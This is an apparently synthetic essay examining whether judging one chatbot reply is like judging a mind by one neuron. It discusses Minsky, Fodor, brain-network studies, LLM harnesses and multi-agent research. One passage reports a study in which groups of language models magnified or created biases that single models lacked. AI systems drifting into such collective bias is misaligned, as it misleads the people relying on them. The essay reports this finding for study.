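# The society-of-mind analogy and where the intelligence of an AI system sits

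## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

The society-of-mind analogy compares an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a mind made of many simple parts. The name comes from *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book in which AI pioneer Marvin Minsky presented a theory of the human mind. People now use the analogy to object to the common practice of judging all of AI by one answer from one program.

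Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a train that reaches Turin before noon on a Sunday, and it names one that runs only on weekdays. A ticket clerk would hardly make that mistake, so she concludes that AI is not intelligent. A critic may answer that she examined only one reply, the text that a language model returned to one request. On this view, a reply is to the whole system roughly what a nerve cell is to a person, and nobody measures a person's intelligence by examining one nerve cell.

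Set out in steps, the criticism runs as follows:

1. Minds consist of parts that are not themselves intelligent.
2. A reply stands to an AI system as such a part stands to a mind.
3. Therefore a verdict on one reply is not a verdict on the system.

Different people usually assert different pieces of this claim, and they rarely argue for all of it at once. Minsky wrote a book defending his thesis that minds consist of unintelligent parts. The comparison between a reply and such a part is much harder to attribute to anyone. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes close, since it treats whole neural networks as members of a larger mind. So does *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which locates intelligence in groups. Neither states the comparison explicitly. The conclusion also has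 support that depends on neither premise. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) warns that failing a single test does not prove a capacity absent, just as passing one does not prove it present.

Even if both premises are granted, the argument only rules out an inference. It does not show that the chatbot's system is intelligent, since most collections of mindless parts are not. The argument also applies to favorable judgments, so someone who reads one brilliant reply and declares that AI has reached genius makes the same mistake as the woman with the train.

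### Minsky's theory

Minsky wanted to know how intelligence can come from things that have none. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, he answered that many little parts, "each mindless by itself", can form a mind if they are joined "in certain very special ways". He called the parts agents. Engineers now use that word for something far larger, so calling his parts "Minsky's agents" helps avoid confusion.

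According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), the theory grew out of a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot looked at structures of children's blocks through cameras and copied them with a mechanical hand. Building it took several years and hundreds of small programs. No single method worked well by itself. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, and it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. But the usual view at the time was that of Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, who had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality", wandering among its goals like an explorer in open country.

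The book's main example again uses blocks. In *The World of Blocks*, a child stacks a tower. One of Minsky's agents, Builder, specialises in towers, but the job is too complicated for one simple agent, so Builder has to activate others. Add puts one more block on top, using Find to locate a block and Get to fetch it. Other jobs include recognising blocks in different lights and behind other things, and moving the arm without knocking the tower over. Even Find's job is harder than it looks, because the nearest block may be holding up the tower.

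Whenever one of these agents has to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler ones. He does this because a theory that left an intelligent part inside the mind would explain nothing, much like the nineteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden in the cabinet.

Someone who watches Builder from the outside would say that it knows how to make towers, while someone who opens it finds a few switches that turn each other on and off. Minsky had a word for each view. His *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agency as an assembly of parts considered for what it can accomplish as a unit. An agent is a part simple enough to understand. The same object can be both: a steering wheel is an agency to a driver, who uses it to change the car's direction, and an agent to a mechanic, who sees one piece in a chain of shafts and gears. This matters for the criticism of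 the woman's verdict because, in Minsky's theory, whether a reply is a part or a whole depends on what one is trying to explain.

Two of his mechanisms have rough counterparts in present-day AI systems. The first is a theory of memory. *K-Lines* (Minsky, 1979) proposes that when a person has an idea worth keeping, the mind makes a "K-line" for it, which can later bring back part of the mental state in which the idea arose. The book's section on K-lines explains this with the example of someone who smears their hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle. Every tool they use gets a red mark, so next time they can take out all the red tools before they start. Similarly, a K-line attaches to those of Minsky's agents that were active when the person solved a problem, and activates them again when a similar problem turns up. Minsky saw that the scheme needed refining, since a wrench that was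 tried but did not fit should not be marked.

The other mechanism is supervision. In *B-Brains*, Minsky divides the brain in two. The A-brain is connected to the outside world, and the B-brain is connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself or has sunk into detail, and can interrupt it without understanding the task. But adding a long column of numbers looks to the B-brain exactly like being stuck in a loop, so it may interrupt that too. Software that retrieves notes from earlier tasks, or halts a model that keeps trying the same failed step, does similar jobs.

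In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky attributes the intelligence of such a patchwork to its diversity. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote. People have many imperfect methods, and when one fails they switch to another, or to a different way of seeing the problem. Having many parts is therefore not enough, because a hundred copies of one program that fail in the same way would leave a mind with no other method to try.

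Selfridge (1959) described a similar idea before Minsky. *Pandemonium* presents a pattern-recognising machine as a hierarchy of "demons". Data demons at the bottom store the input and pass it on. Computational demons above them carry out calculations on it. Cognitive demons then weigh the results, and each produces a "shriek" whose loudness reflects how well the evidence fits. A decision demon at the top only picks the loudest shriek. Selfridge argued on engineering grounds that handling data in parallel is often easier, and that a collection of nearly independent modules is simpler to modify than a machine in which everything affects everything else.

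The first premise is much safer in its bare form than in Minsky's detailed theory. Anyone who thinks that a brain produces a mind, and that single brain cells do not think, already accepts the bare premise. The detailed theory is persuasive and draws on some hard experience of robotics, but nobody has built a working mind from it. Minsky conceded in his glossary that nobody had yet simulated the theories in the book, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough. Seventeen years later, Singh could still find few attempts to implement much of them.

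### The idea returns with language models

Large language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, revived the idea because they can exchange messages in ordinary English. Zhuge and colleagues built what they called natural-language societies of mind this way, with up to 129 members. Like Selfridge, they valued being able to change one module without changing the rest. If all members communicate in English, a builder can add a new one without redesigning the connections.

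In the clearest experiment by Zhuge and colleagues, five networks answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. Two were copies of a language model, acting as "organizer" and "leader", and three were models that could process images. The organizer read the question and posed a smaller one. The three image models answered it, the organizer used their answers to pose another, and this went on for a set number of rounds. The organizer then summarised the exchange and the leader chose the final answer. The group got 67.42% of the test questions right, against 60.3% for the best single model in the comparison. The result improved gradually as the number of image models rose from one to three. A version in which the members voted did worse than the version with a leader, and the researchers suspected that the image models were too weak at language to vote well.

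These networks date from 2023 or earlier, and later models are far more capable, so the results are out of date. They were also weaker evidence than they looked, because the single model that scored 60.3% was not a member of the group, and the group ran five networks over several rounds for every question. The seven-point gap therefore combines the effect of organisation with the effects of using different networks and more computing. In another experiment, on generating three-dimensional models, further discussion brought no significant improvement after two rounds.

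The members of these societies are also very unlike Minsky's agents. Minsky kept the word "community" for organisations of people because he did not want to suggest that a mind resembles one. As Singh points out, his agents are specialised, whereas people are general-purpose, and most of the agents are too simple to understand each other's signals. A language model that can discuss a photograph in English is much closer to a person on a committee. Zhuge and colleagues remark that, in principle, any ordinary neural network could count as a society of mind, because it consists of many simple connected units. If that is right, a single model is already a society. The line between part and whole could then fall at the unit, the model or the group of models, so drawing it at the reply needs a separate argument.

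Evans and colleagues (2026) go further than anyone above. They argue that intelligence is plural and social by nature, and that human intelligence is "already a collective property", so they reject the old forecast that AI will end in one gigantic mind. Their evidence is mostly historical. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let people accumulate knowledge without each person having to work it out again, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They write that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect more powerful AI to come from building richer societies of people and machines.

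The essay makes a fair case that an organisation can do things that none of its members can do or even understand, but its example of the scribe proves less than it seems to. The scribe could read, count and argue, so he was an intelligent part, which Minsky's rule forbids. Evans and colleagues also contend that the best reasoning models carry on a kind of debate in the working they write out before they answer. If so, one reply may contain a small society. That would cast doubt on the premise that a reply is a mindless part, which Evans and colleagues might be expected to defend.

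### Three strengths of the claim

Critics who tell the woman she looked in the wrong place could mean at least three things, and they often shift from one to another.

The mildest claim is that one reply is weak evidence. She saw one answer to one question, and the next attempt might have been right. One wrong answer in an oral exam is weak evidence about a student for the same reason, so the claim doesn't depend on a theory of mind or a comparison to nerve cells. Van Duijn and colleagues make the point with a child who fails a psychological test because she didn't understand how the examiner worded the question. Anyone who makes the mild claim should say how many replies would be enough, because otherwise it could excuse any number of failures.

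A stronger, factual claim that people can test is that the assembled system can do things that no single reply can. For example, a model with a timetable to search and a way to check its answer may find the right train every time. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a case in which language models failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably well once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification. It is hard to tell whether such a gain comes from the organisation, from one useful tool or simply from more computing.

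The strongest claim is that only systems can have intelligence, so it is a mistake even to ask whether a reply, or perhaps a model, shows any. Minsky wrote of Builder: "As agent, it cannot know anything at all." Evans and colleagues lean toward this view, although they also call the members of their future societies minds. This claim is the hardest to test because its defenders can answer every counterexample. If one model solves a hard problem alone, they can say that the model is itself a society. That makes the claim close to true by definition. Minsky's glossary also treats "intelligence" as a word for whatever mental skills "we admire but don't yet understand". On that reading, there may be no single thing to locate, and the useful question is which skills appear at which level.

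Evidence for a milder claim is not enough to establish a stronger one. Showing that the chatbot gets the train right nine times in ten would refute the woman's verdict, but we still wouldn't know whether assembly adds anything.

### One request, followed through a product

The core of the system that answered the woman's question is the model, a trained network. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and conversation does not change them. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Most products pick each token partly at random, so the same model can name the right train at one moment and the wrong train the next. A reply is the text the model returns to one request, together with any reasoning it wrote before answering.

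Before reaching the model, her question passes through the harness, the software around the model, which older texts call a scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic large language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness puts standing instructions before her question, adds descriptions of the available tools and perhaps some notes from earlier conversations, and sends the whole text to the model. Those notes matter because a model without a harness has no memory beyond the text it is given and whatever training left in the weights.

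The first reply may be a request to search a timetable for Sunday trains to Turin. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The second reply may be a request to search from a different departure station. This continues until a reply contains an answer, which the harness displays. The woman might see only the last of six replies. The earlier ones are steps inside the system, and they are the best candidates for the role of "part" in the critic's argument.

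A model that runs in a harness and acts over many steps like this is an agent. Minsky used the word for the smallest items in his theory, each about the size of a subroutine, but it now also refers to something that contains a complete language model. The assembled system is everything that works together to produce the result: the model or models, the harness, the search tool, any program that checks the answer, and anyone who has to approve the booking. If several agents exchange messages, or the software combines their outputs, the assembled system is a multi-agent system.

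One product name can cover several models, with a routing program that sends easy-looking questions to a cheaper one. The product may also run several attempts in parallel and show only the answer that most of them reached, or the one that a checker scored highest. Minsky knew the underlying method as "generate and test", and his *Glossary and Bibliography* adds that it depends on already having some way to recognise a solution. Users normally see none of this, so two people who type the same question into the same chatbot may unknowingly be judging different models with different tools.

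So the wrong train could have several causes. The router may have picked a weak model, the harness may have offered no timetable search, or the timetable may have been out of date. Or the model may have had the right timetable and misread the column for Sundays, which would count against the model far more than the other failures would. "AI is not intelligent" does not distinguish between these cases because it doesn't specify a unit of judgement, the thing being judged. The critic has a problem as well. If routing, tools and parallel attempts had already shaped the answer, then the woman did judge an assembled system, and her mistake was to judge it on one try.

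Deciding between them takes several steps, and the order matters. The first is to compare a reply with neurons and brain modules, because the argument loses its middle premise if a reply resembles neither. The second is to consider the philosophical objections to crediting a whole with something its parts lack. The practical steps follow: to choose the unit of judgement and collect enough replies from it, to calculate what combining replies could add, and to test whether many agents still beat one when both are limited to the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. The next step is to change the harness while keeping the model fixed, which separates what each contributes. The last is to look inside a single model for the society that Evans and colleagues believe is already there.

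## Test the comparison with neurons and brain modules

The second premise of the criticism is that a reply is to an AI system what a mindless part is to a mind. People who make this comparison usually liken the reply to either a neuron, which is a single nerve cell, or a brain module, which is a larger piece of brain that does one job, such as recognising faces. A module can do far more than a neuron, so the comparison could fail for one and hold for the other.

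### A reply and a neuron

The comparison with neurons is attractive because a person reads English with billions of neurons, none of which understands a word of it. A researcher who recorded one of these neurons while the person read a newspaper would see only brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and could not tell from them whether the person was literate.

However, a neuron has no general competence, whereas the same model can translate a letter, write a working program or solve a hard mathematical problem in a single reply. If it solves the problem with no tools and no help from another model, it had that ability before anybody built a system around it, although a harness might add more.

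A spike also means little outside its circuit. The same pulse could help someone see a red light or bend a finger, depending on which cells receive it. A reply, though, is text in a language millions of people share, so the woman can check it against the railway's timetable without knowing anything about the software. The replies she never sees are somewhat more like a neuron's output, because a request to search for Sunday trains is useless until the harness acts on it. But an engineer who finds that request in a log can still see at once whether the search was sensible.

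The connections also form differently. In a brain, growth and experience adjust them together, so each cell's contribution comes to depend on what the others do. Programmers write most harnesses by hand and can often swap in a different model in an afternoon. Developers mostly train language models in isolation, to respond to users rather than to each other, as *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) points out. Some developers now train models to use tools, which narrows the gap, but people still design most of the arrangement around the model.

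A more basic mismatch is that a neuron is a component of the brain, while a reply is something the model produces. The neuron keeps working after each spike, whereas a reply is finished once the model has written it. A reply is most like something a person says. A neuron is most like one of the simple units inside the model's network, and a 500-token reply takes about 500 passes through that network's layers. Judging someone by one remark is risky, but it is much more reasonable than judging them by one cell.

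### How complicated a neuron is

People who make the comparison often picture a neuron as a simple switch. The units in artificial networks encourage this picture, since each one does little more than add up its weighted inputs and pass on a result. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested the picture by asking how large an artificial network must be to imitate one biological neuron.

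They began with a textbook model of a neuron, which adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit, trained on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity, predicted this model's spikes almost perfectly, to the millisecond. The researchers then turned to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a large branching neuron, from the cortex of a rat. They tried many ordinary networks, but none fit well. They got a good fit with a network that scans its input across time and has seven layers of 128 channels each. On new input, this network scored 0.991 on a measure of how reliably it ranked moments with a spike above moments without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

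The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to imitate a cortical neuron. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels on the cell's branches whose effect depends on neighbouring inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, imitating one cortical neuron takes roughly 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons. Human cells may need more, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found them consistently harder to imitate than rat cells.

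These results show that a neuron is more than a simple switch, so matching neurons to artificial units one for one undercounts the units needed. But Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a computer model of a cell receiving random input, not a living cell at work. They also found a network size that succeeds without proving that no smaller network would, and ELSC's summary leaves open how much of a neuron's capacity the brain uses.

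This work supports the first premise, that minds consist of unintelligent parts, but not the second, because it gives no reason to count a reply among those parts. A cell that takes seven layers to imitate still only converts incoming signals into spikes, and it does not understand English. A part can therefore be a complicated calculator and still lack every ability that people have in mind when they call a person intelligent.

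### Fodor's modules

A brain module is a better candidate because it does a recognisable job. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its best-known form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules each handle one kind of input, work fast and automatically, and have little access to information elsewhere in the mind. Fodor called this limited access informational encapsulation and considered it their most important feature.

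A familiar visual illusion shows what he meant. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads that point outward and the other in arrowheads that point inward. People who have measured both lines still see one as longer, so knowing the lengths does not change what they see. Fodor thought that understanding speech works similarly, since people cannot choose to hear a sentence in their own language as noise.

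Fodor thought only part of the mind was modular. Modules deliver their results to what he called central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. Central systems cannot be encapsulated, because any fact may matter to any question. Someone deciding whether a Sunday train will run might use a poster about engineering work, a news item about a strike and the date of a public holiday. Fodor also argued that people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. He doubted that cognitive science would explain such processes soon. His theory therefore differs from Minsky's, in which simple parts make up the whole mind, including the parts that plan and decide.

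By Fodor's main criterion, a language model looks more like a central system than a module. It accepts text on any subject, and anything in that text can affect the answer. If the woman mentions a strike in her first sentence, the model can take it into account when it names a train in the last sentence of its reply. The model resembles a module in that it can use only its weights and the text it receives, but Fodor's modules are also restricted in subject. The timetable search fits his description far better, since it takes one kind of query, answers quickly and doesn't use news about strikes. An assembled system may well contain modules, but the language model is the part that fits the description worst.

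### The language network

Many people would reject that conclusion because of neuroscientists' findings about language. They would say that a language model corresponds to the brain's language area, and that thinking happens elsewhere. This is the most serious version of the module comparison, and it rests on two kinds of evidence.

The first comes from brain scans. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) describe a set of connected areas, usually in the left half of the brain, that they call the language network. To find it in a person, researchers compare brain activity while the person processes sentences with activity during a similar task without language, such as reading made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences form the network. It responds to spoken, written and signed sentences, and it is active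 when people produce language as well as when they understand it.

Researchers can then give the same person other tasks. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) lists arithmetic, logic, computer code and music among the activities that do not engage the language network. Mathematics, logic and code engage the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task. A third network responds when people work out what someone else is thinking.

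A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. To find that out, researchers study people with brain damage. They look especially for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. Both patients are needed because if doctors only saw people who had lost language and kept arithmetic, the reason might be that arithmetic is easier and so survives damage better.

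People with global aphasia have lost almost all ability to speak or understand language. Mahowald and colleagues report that some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about causes and handle complicated social situations. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that thought can also be impaired while language stays intact. They limit their conclusion to mature brains. Whether children need language to develop some kinds of thinking remains controversial.

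Mahowald and colleagues apply this to language models by separating two abilities. Formal competence means getting the language right, for example knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They found that models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence remained patchy. They also warn against assuming that a system good at language must be good at thought, or that one bad at thought must be bad at language. The woman would be making the first mistake if she trusted the chatbot about a wrong train because its prose was perfect.

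### Is a language model only the language area?

The slogan is stronger than this evidence supports. Mahowald and colleagues themselves write that a model can acquire non-linguistic abilities from text because so much human knowledge passes through language. Their assessment of functional competence also covers only models from 2024 and earlier. Models in 2026 still make odd mistakes, but they write and repair software and solve mathematical problems that defeat most people who studied the subject at university. In a human brain, mathematics and code depend mainly on areas outside the language network, so a model that writes a correct program in one reply has done something that a language area alone apparently could not do.

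A defender of the slogan may answer that the model imitates reasoning by means of language. They may be right, but they have then conceded that the model reasons with whatever machinery it has, so we can no longer infer what it lacks from where reasoning happens in human brains. The word "language" in "language model" describes what developers trained the network on, which is weak evidence about what the network learned.

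Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether five models separate formal from functional mechanisms, as neuroscientists report that brains do. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform the task by itself. To test a candidate circuit, they ran the model on a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb, and replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from a run on "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are", the circuit contained what the task required.

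If models had a language area like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with those for functional tasks. The formal circuits did overlap little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other, so the researchers found no single language area. But when they used the circuit for one task to perform another, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks than on formal ones. This suggests a partial separation, with some shared mechanisms that the overlap measure misses.

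The study is evidence against treating a whole model as one module. The models contained circuits for both kinds of task, so if a brain's division of labour has any counterpart in AI, part of it lies inside the model. The evidence is limited, though, because the study covered only five models and its short tasks are very different from writing a program.

### Evidence against tidy modules

The neuroscience is less settled than the slogan implies. Hanna and colleagues note that some critics think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on brain scans, while others question the division between formal and functional language altogether.

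There is also contrary evidence from patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes work linking damage in the brain's language areas to worse reasoning. One test was Raven's Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. Performance on items that require working out a relationship depended on a region at the back of the left temporal lobe that is critical for language. Performance on items that only require matching a pattern depended on visual areas. The researchers caution that language and reasoning may use distinct networks that partly overlap, in which case one stroke could damage both.

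Neural reuse, a theory Michael Anderson defended in *Neural reuse: A fundamental organizational principle of the brain* (2010), poses a broader challenge. Anderson argued that brains routinely put old circuits to new purposes, so a typical region contributes to many activities. Textbooks associate Broca's area with speech, for example, but studies also link it to planning and imitating movements. On this view, the brain has far fewer specialized regions than Fodor's picture suggests, and activities differ largely in which regions work together.

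Fedorenko and colleagues blame much of the confusion about Broca's area on researchers who define areas by anatomy instead of function and mix up speech with language. An area that plans speech movements can lie close to one that handles meaning, and if a study treats them as a single region, that region will seem to do both jobs. This is a good reason to distrust some of the evidence for reuse, but it does not show that every apparent case disappears under closer measurement.

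Other researchers have looked for general intelligence in the brain as a whole. General intelligence, or *g*, is the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) examined 831 healthy young adults. Differences in *g* were related to connections across several networks, including weak links between distant regions, and to regions that help coordinate the rest of the brain. The study presents this as evidence against theories that locate *g* in one main region or network.

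This seems to support the critic's claim that intelligence belongs to the whole, though the effects are modest. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* had nearly 39,000 participants, and its strongest associations between wiring and general ability approached 0.3. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the differences between people. *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* found that measures of coordination overlap too much to be tied to separate domains of intelligence.

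These studies also explain why some people score higher than others, not how people are able to think. If everybody had an equally good copy of some essential part, that part would not show up in the correlations. Even if intelligence depends on the whole brain, that doesn't settle what counts as the whole in an AI system. A language model is a large network whose parts developed together in training, so the finding might apply to the model alone just as well as to the model plus its tools.

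The slogan is therefore hard to defend whether or not the brain separates language from reasoning. If both use the same networks, a model could resemble a language area and still reason. If they use separate networks, models now do too many of the other networks' tasks to be compared to a language area alone.

### Errors about parts and wholes

Arguments of this kind are prone to the fallacies of composition and division. Composition is the mistake of assuming that the whole has a property because its parts do. For example, someone might learn that a model cannot remember yesterday's conversation and conclude that the chatbot cannot either, overlooking the notes that its harness keeps. Someone who sees the chatbot find the right train every time and concludes that the model knows the railway timetable, when a search tool found the trains, commits the fallacy of division by attributing a property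 of the whole to one of its parts.

Neither inference is always wrong. If every part of a machine is metal, so is the machine. If a harness only passes the question to the model and displays the answer, a judgment about the model's answers also applies to the product's. The risk of error grows with how much the assembly adds, and we can't learn how much it adds by thinking about neurons.

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker describe a related error in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They object to scientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. They argue that these words get their meaning from what whole people say and do. A person can show that she believes it will rain by taking an umbrella, but a brain can't do anything like that. They use the term "mereological fallacy" for crediting a part of a person with what only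 the whole person does (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). In their view, the claim that a brain believes something is neither true nor false, because nobody has given it a meaning.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who had long described the mind as a team of simpler parts, replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). He agreed that describing a person differs importantly from describing the person's parts, a distinction he had drawn himself decades earlier. But he denied that ordinary usage settles what scientists may say. A young child may "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor before she properly understands what a doctor is. Dennett thought parts of a brain or a robot can likewise have weakened versions of belief, and that scientists should keep such descriptions where they help explain and predict. The weaker versions also let a theory break down an intelligent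 whole into less and less intelligent parts, as Minsky wanted to do.

We can apply Bennett and Hacker's rule against crediting a part with what belongs to the whole only if we already know what the whole is. For a person, it is the living human being, but for AI it could be the model, the agent or the assembled system, and the rule gives no way to choose. Critics of the woman's verdict who cite the rule, because calling a reply intelligent seems to break it, would therefore first have to say what the whole is. Bennett and Hacker might well refuse to call any of the candidates intelligent.

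Dennett's approach is more useful here because it makes the choice depend partly on evidence. Saying that a neuron is looking for a train hardly helps anyone predict what it will do. Saying the same of a model in the middle of a search helps a good deal, because an engineer can use it to guess what the model will request next. But people can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be warm, so passing Dennett's test would show that a description is worth using, not that the thing described is intelligent.

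### What a working demonstration proves

Perhaps building a society of mind can settle the question that the analogy cannot. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which many modules run at the same time, each at its own pace. The modules send each other messages in ordinary language and share a database of memories. The researchers call the result a practical realisation of Minsky's theory, and say its behaviour supports the theory and suggests that self-awareness may arise from the interaction of simpler processes.

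Their first case, Plantbot, joins a living plant to a small robot on wheels. One module turns soil readings into sentences such as "The soil is dry", others describe what the camera and microphone pick up, and another decides whether the robot should move. Their second case, ALTER3, is a humanoid robot with more than 20 modules. Some summarise or delete memories, some predict what visitors will do, three hold a running conversation among themselves, and another writes and updates the robot's autobiography. ALTER3 talked with visitors at an architecture exhibition in Venice in 2025, and the researchers recorded its modules for about 14 hours.

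In its striking autobiography, the robot gives its name, describes a man in a grey blazer and considers a suggestion from one of its inner voices that it should juggle flaming torches. Maruyama and colleagues see emerging personality traits here, but they report no comparison with a single model given the same memories and the same task. Language models are trained on many memoirs, so one call to one model might produce something equally vivid. The researchers also didn't remove modules one at a time to see which mattered.

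Two further details weaken the link to Minsky. Most of the modules call a complete language model, so they differ from Minsky's agents as much as the members of Zhuge and colleagues' societies do. The prompts also supply some of what the researchers hoped to find. The prompt for the inner voices includes the sentence "You are one of the agents that make up the consciousness," so when such a system talks about an inner life, it may just be following instructions.

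The demonstration does show that many modules can run for hours and keep up a conversation with the public without a central program scheduling every step, which is a respectable engineering result. But it is very little evidence about whether the arrangement is more intelligent than its best module, because nobody measured that module alone.

The problem extends beyond one robot. La Malfa and colleagues surveyed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in groups of language models, meaning behaviour that the group shows but its members don't show alone. Only a few defined a clear way to measure it. In most, the researchers let the system run and then described the most interesting things that happened. La Malfa and colleagues ask whether such behaviour comes from the group or is what a powerful general-purpose model would do anyway.

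La Malfa and colleagues also doubt that many of these groups deserve to be called multi-agent systems. Researchers have studied such systems since the 1980s, and they usually expect an intelligent agent to react to its surroundings, take initiative and interact with other agents by cooperating, competing or negotiating. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models can do the first two but find the third largely missing. The developer typically assigns the roles in a prompt, and a controlling program decides which model receives which output. In one well-known system, two models that were supposed to cooperate sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in endless exchanges. Agents that each act on their own schedule, as people in an office do, are also rare. The survey found only 22 papers that dealt with them explicitly, in a field where one reading list has more than 1,400 entries. The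 modules of Maruyama and colleagues do run this way, so that criticism doesn't apply to them.

Some developers would reply, as La Malfa and colleagues report, that a controlling program works perfectly well and that agents need no social training to be useful. As engineering advice, this may be right. La Malfa and colleagues also report a defence of the looser studies, that biologists recognised flocking by watching birds. But biologists could see that a lone bird does not flock. One language model agent can often do the group's whole task, so watching the group proves much less unless it is compared with one agent working alone.

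The criticism weakens the version of the society-of-mind claim that Evans and colleagues favour, in which intelligence grows out of social life. Independent answers followed by a vote do not support that idea, even when the vote improves the result. The criticism matters less for Minsky's version, because his agents do not negotiate or reason about each other's intentions. A group of models could therefore lack all social ability and still be a society in his sense.

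Groups can still differ measurably from their members. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared the biases of individual language models with those of groups of various sizes. Interaction could magnify a bias that the individuals already had, create a new one or reverse what they preferred alone. These effects did not grow in proportion to group size. The study measured bias rather than ability, and some of the groups presumably behaved worse than a single model would have. But it shows that testing one member can give a wrong idea of the group, and testing a group of one size can give a wrong idea of a larger one.

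A brain has abilities that none of its neurons has. An AI system may also have abilities that none of its parts has, but a reply is not enough like a neuron or a brain module for us to assume so. Only measurement can confirm it. For the woman's chatbot, that means asking the model the same railway questions with and without the timetable search and the rest of the system, and counting how often it names the right train.

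## Weigh the philosophical objections to crediting the whole

Suppose the railway test supports the critic. The model alone often names a train that does not run on Sundays, but with the timetable search and a program that checks each answer, the chatbot gets every question right. The whole system clearly performs better than the model, but some philosophers would still deny that it is intelligent, and others would credit something smaller or larger than the system.

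Much of the disagreement arises because people use "intelligent" to mean performance, understanding or consciousness. Performance is how well something does a task, which anyone can measure. Understanding requires that words mean something to whoever uses them, so that "Turin" stands for a city and isn't just a string of letters. Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. A system could perform well without understanding or consciousness, so an argument that it lacks one of the three may not show that it lacks the others.

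Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary user chats with the machine and sees no reason to doubt it, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for abilities it lacks. Someone who takes a chatbot's word for which train to board has judged it in the first way. Rapaport is probably right that such judgments will shape how people treat chatbots. But the same machine can convince the user and fail the expert's test, so we still need to know what they disagree about.

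### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known objection is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked alone in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, and he follows rules written in English that tell him which symbols to send back, identifying the symbols only by their shape. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

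Searle was attacking claims about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program has to work out that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Searle grants that a program could do this arbitrarily well, so his argument has no bearing on performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates his narrow conclusion from a broader one. The narrow conclusion, which is all a verdict on AI needs, is that programming a computer can produce the appearance of understanding but not real understanding. The broader one is that human minds are not computers.

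According to the systems reply to Searle, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and this whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reply as a complaint that the example directs attention to the wrong agent, which is almost exactly what the critic tells the woman.

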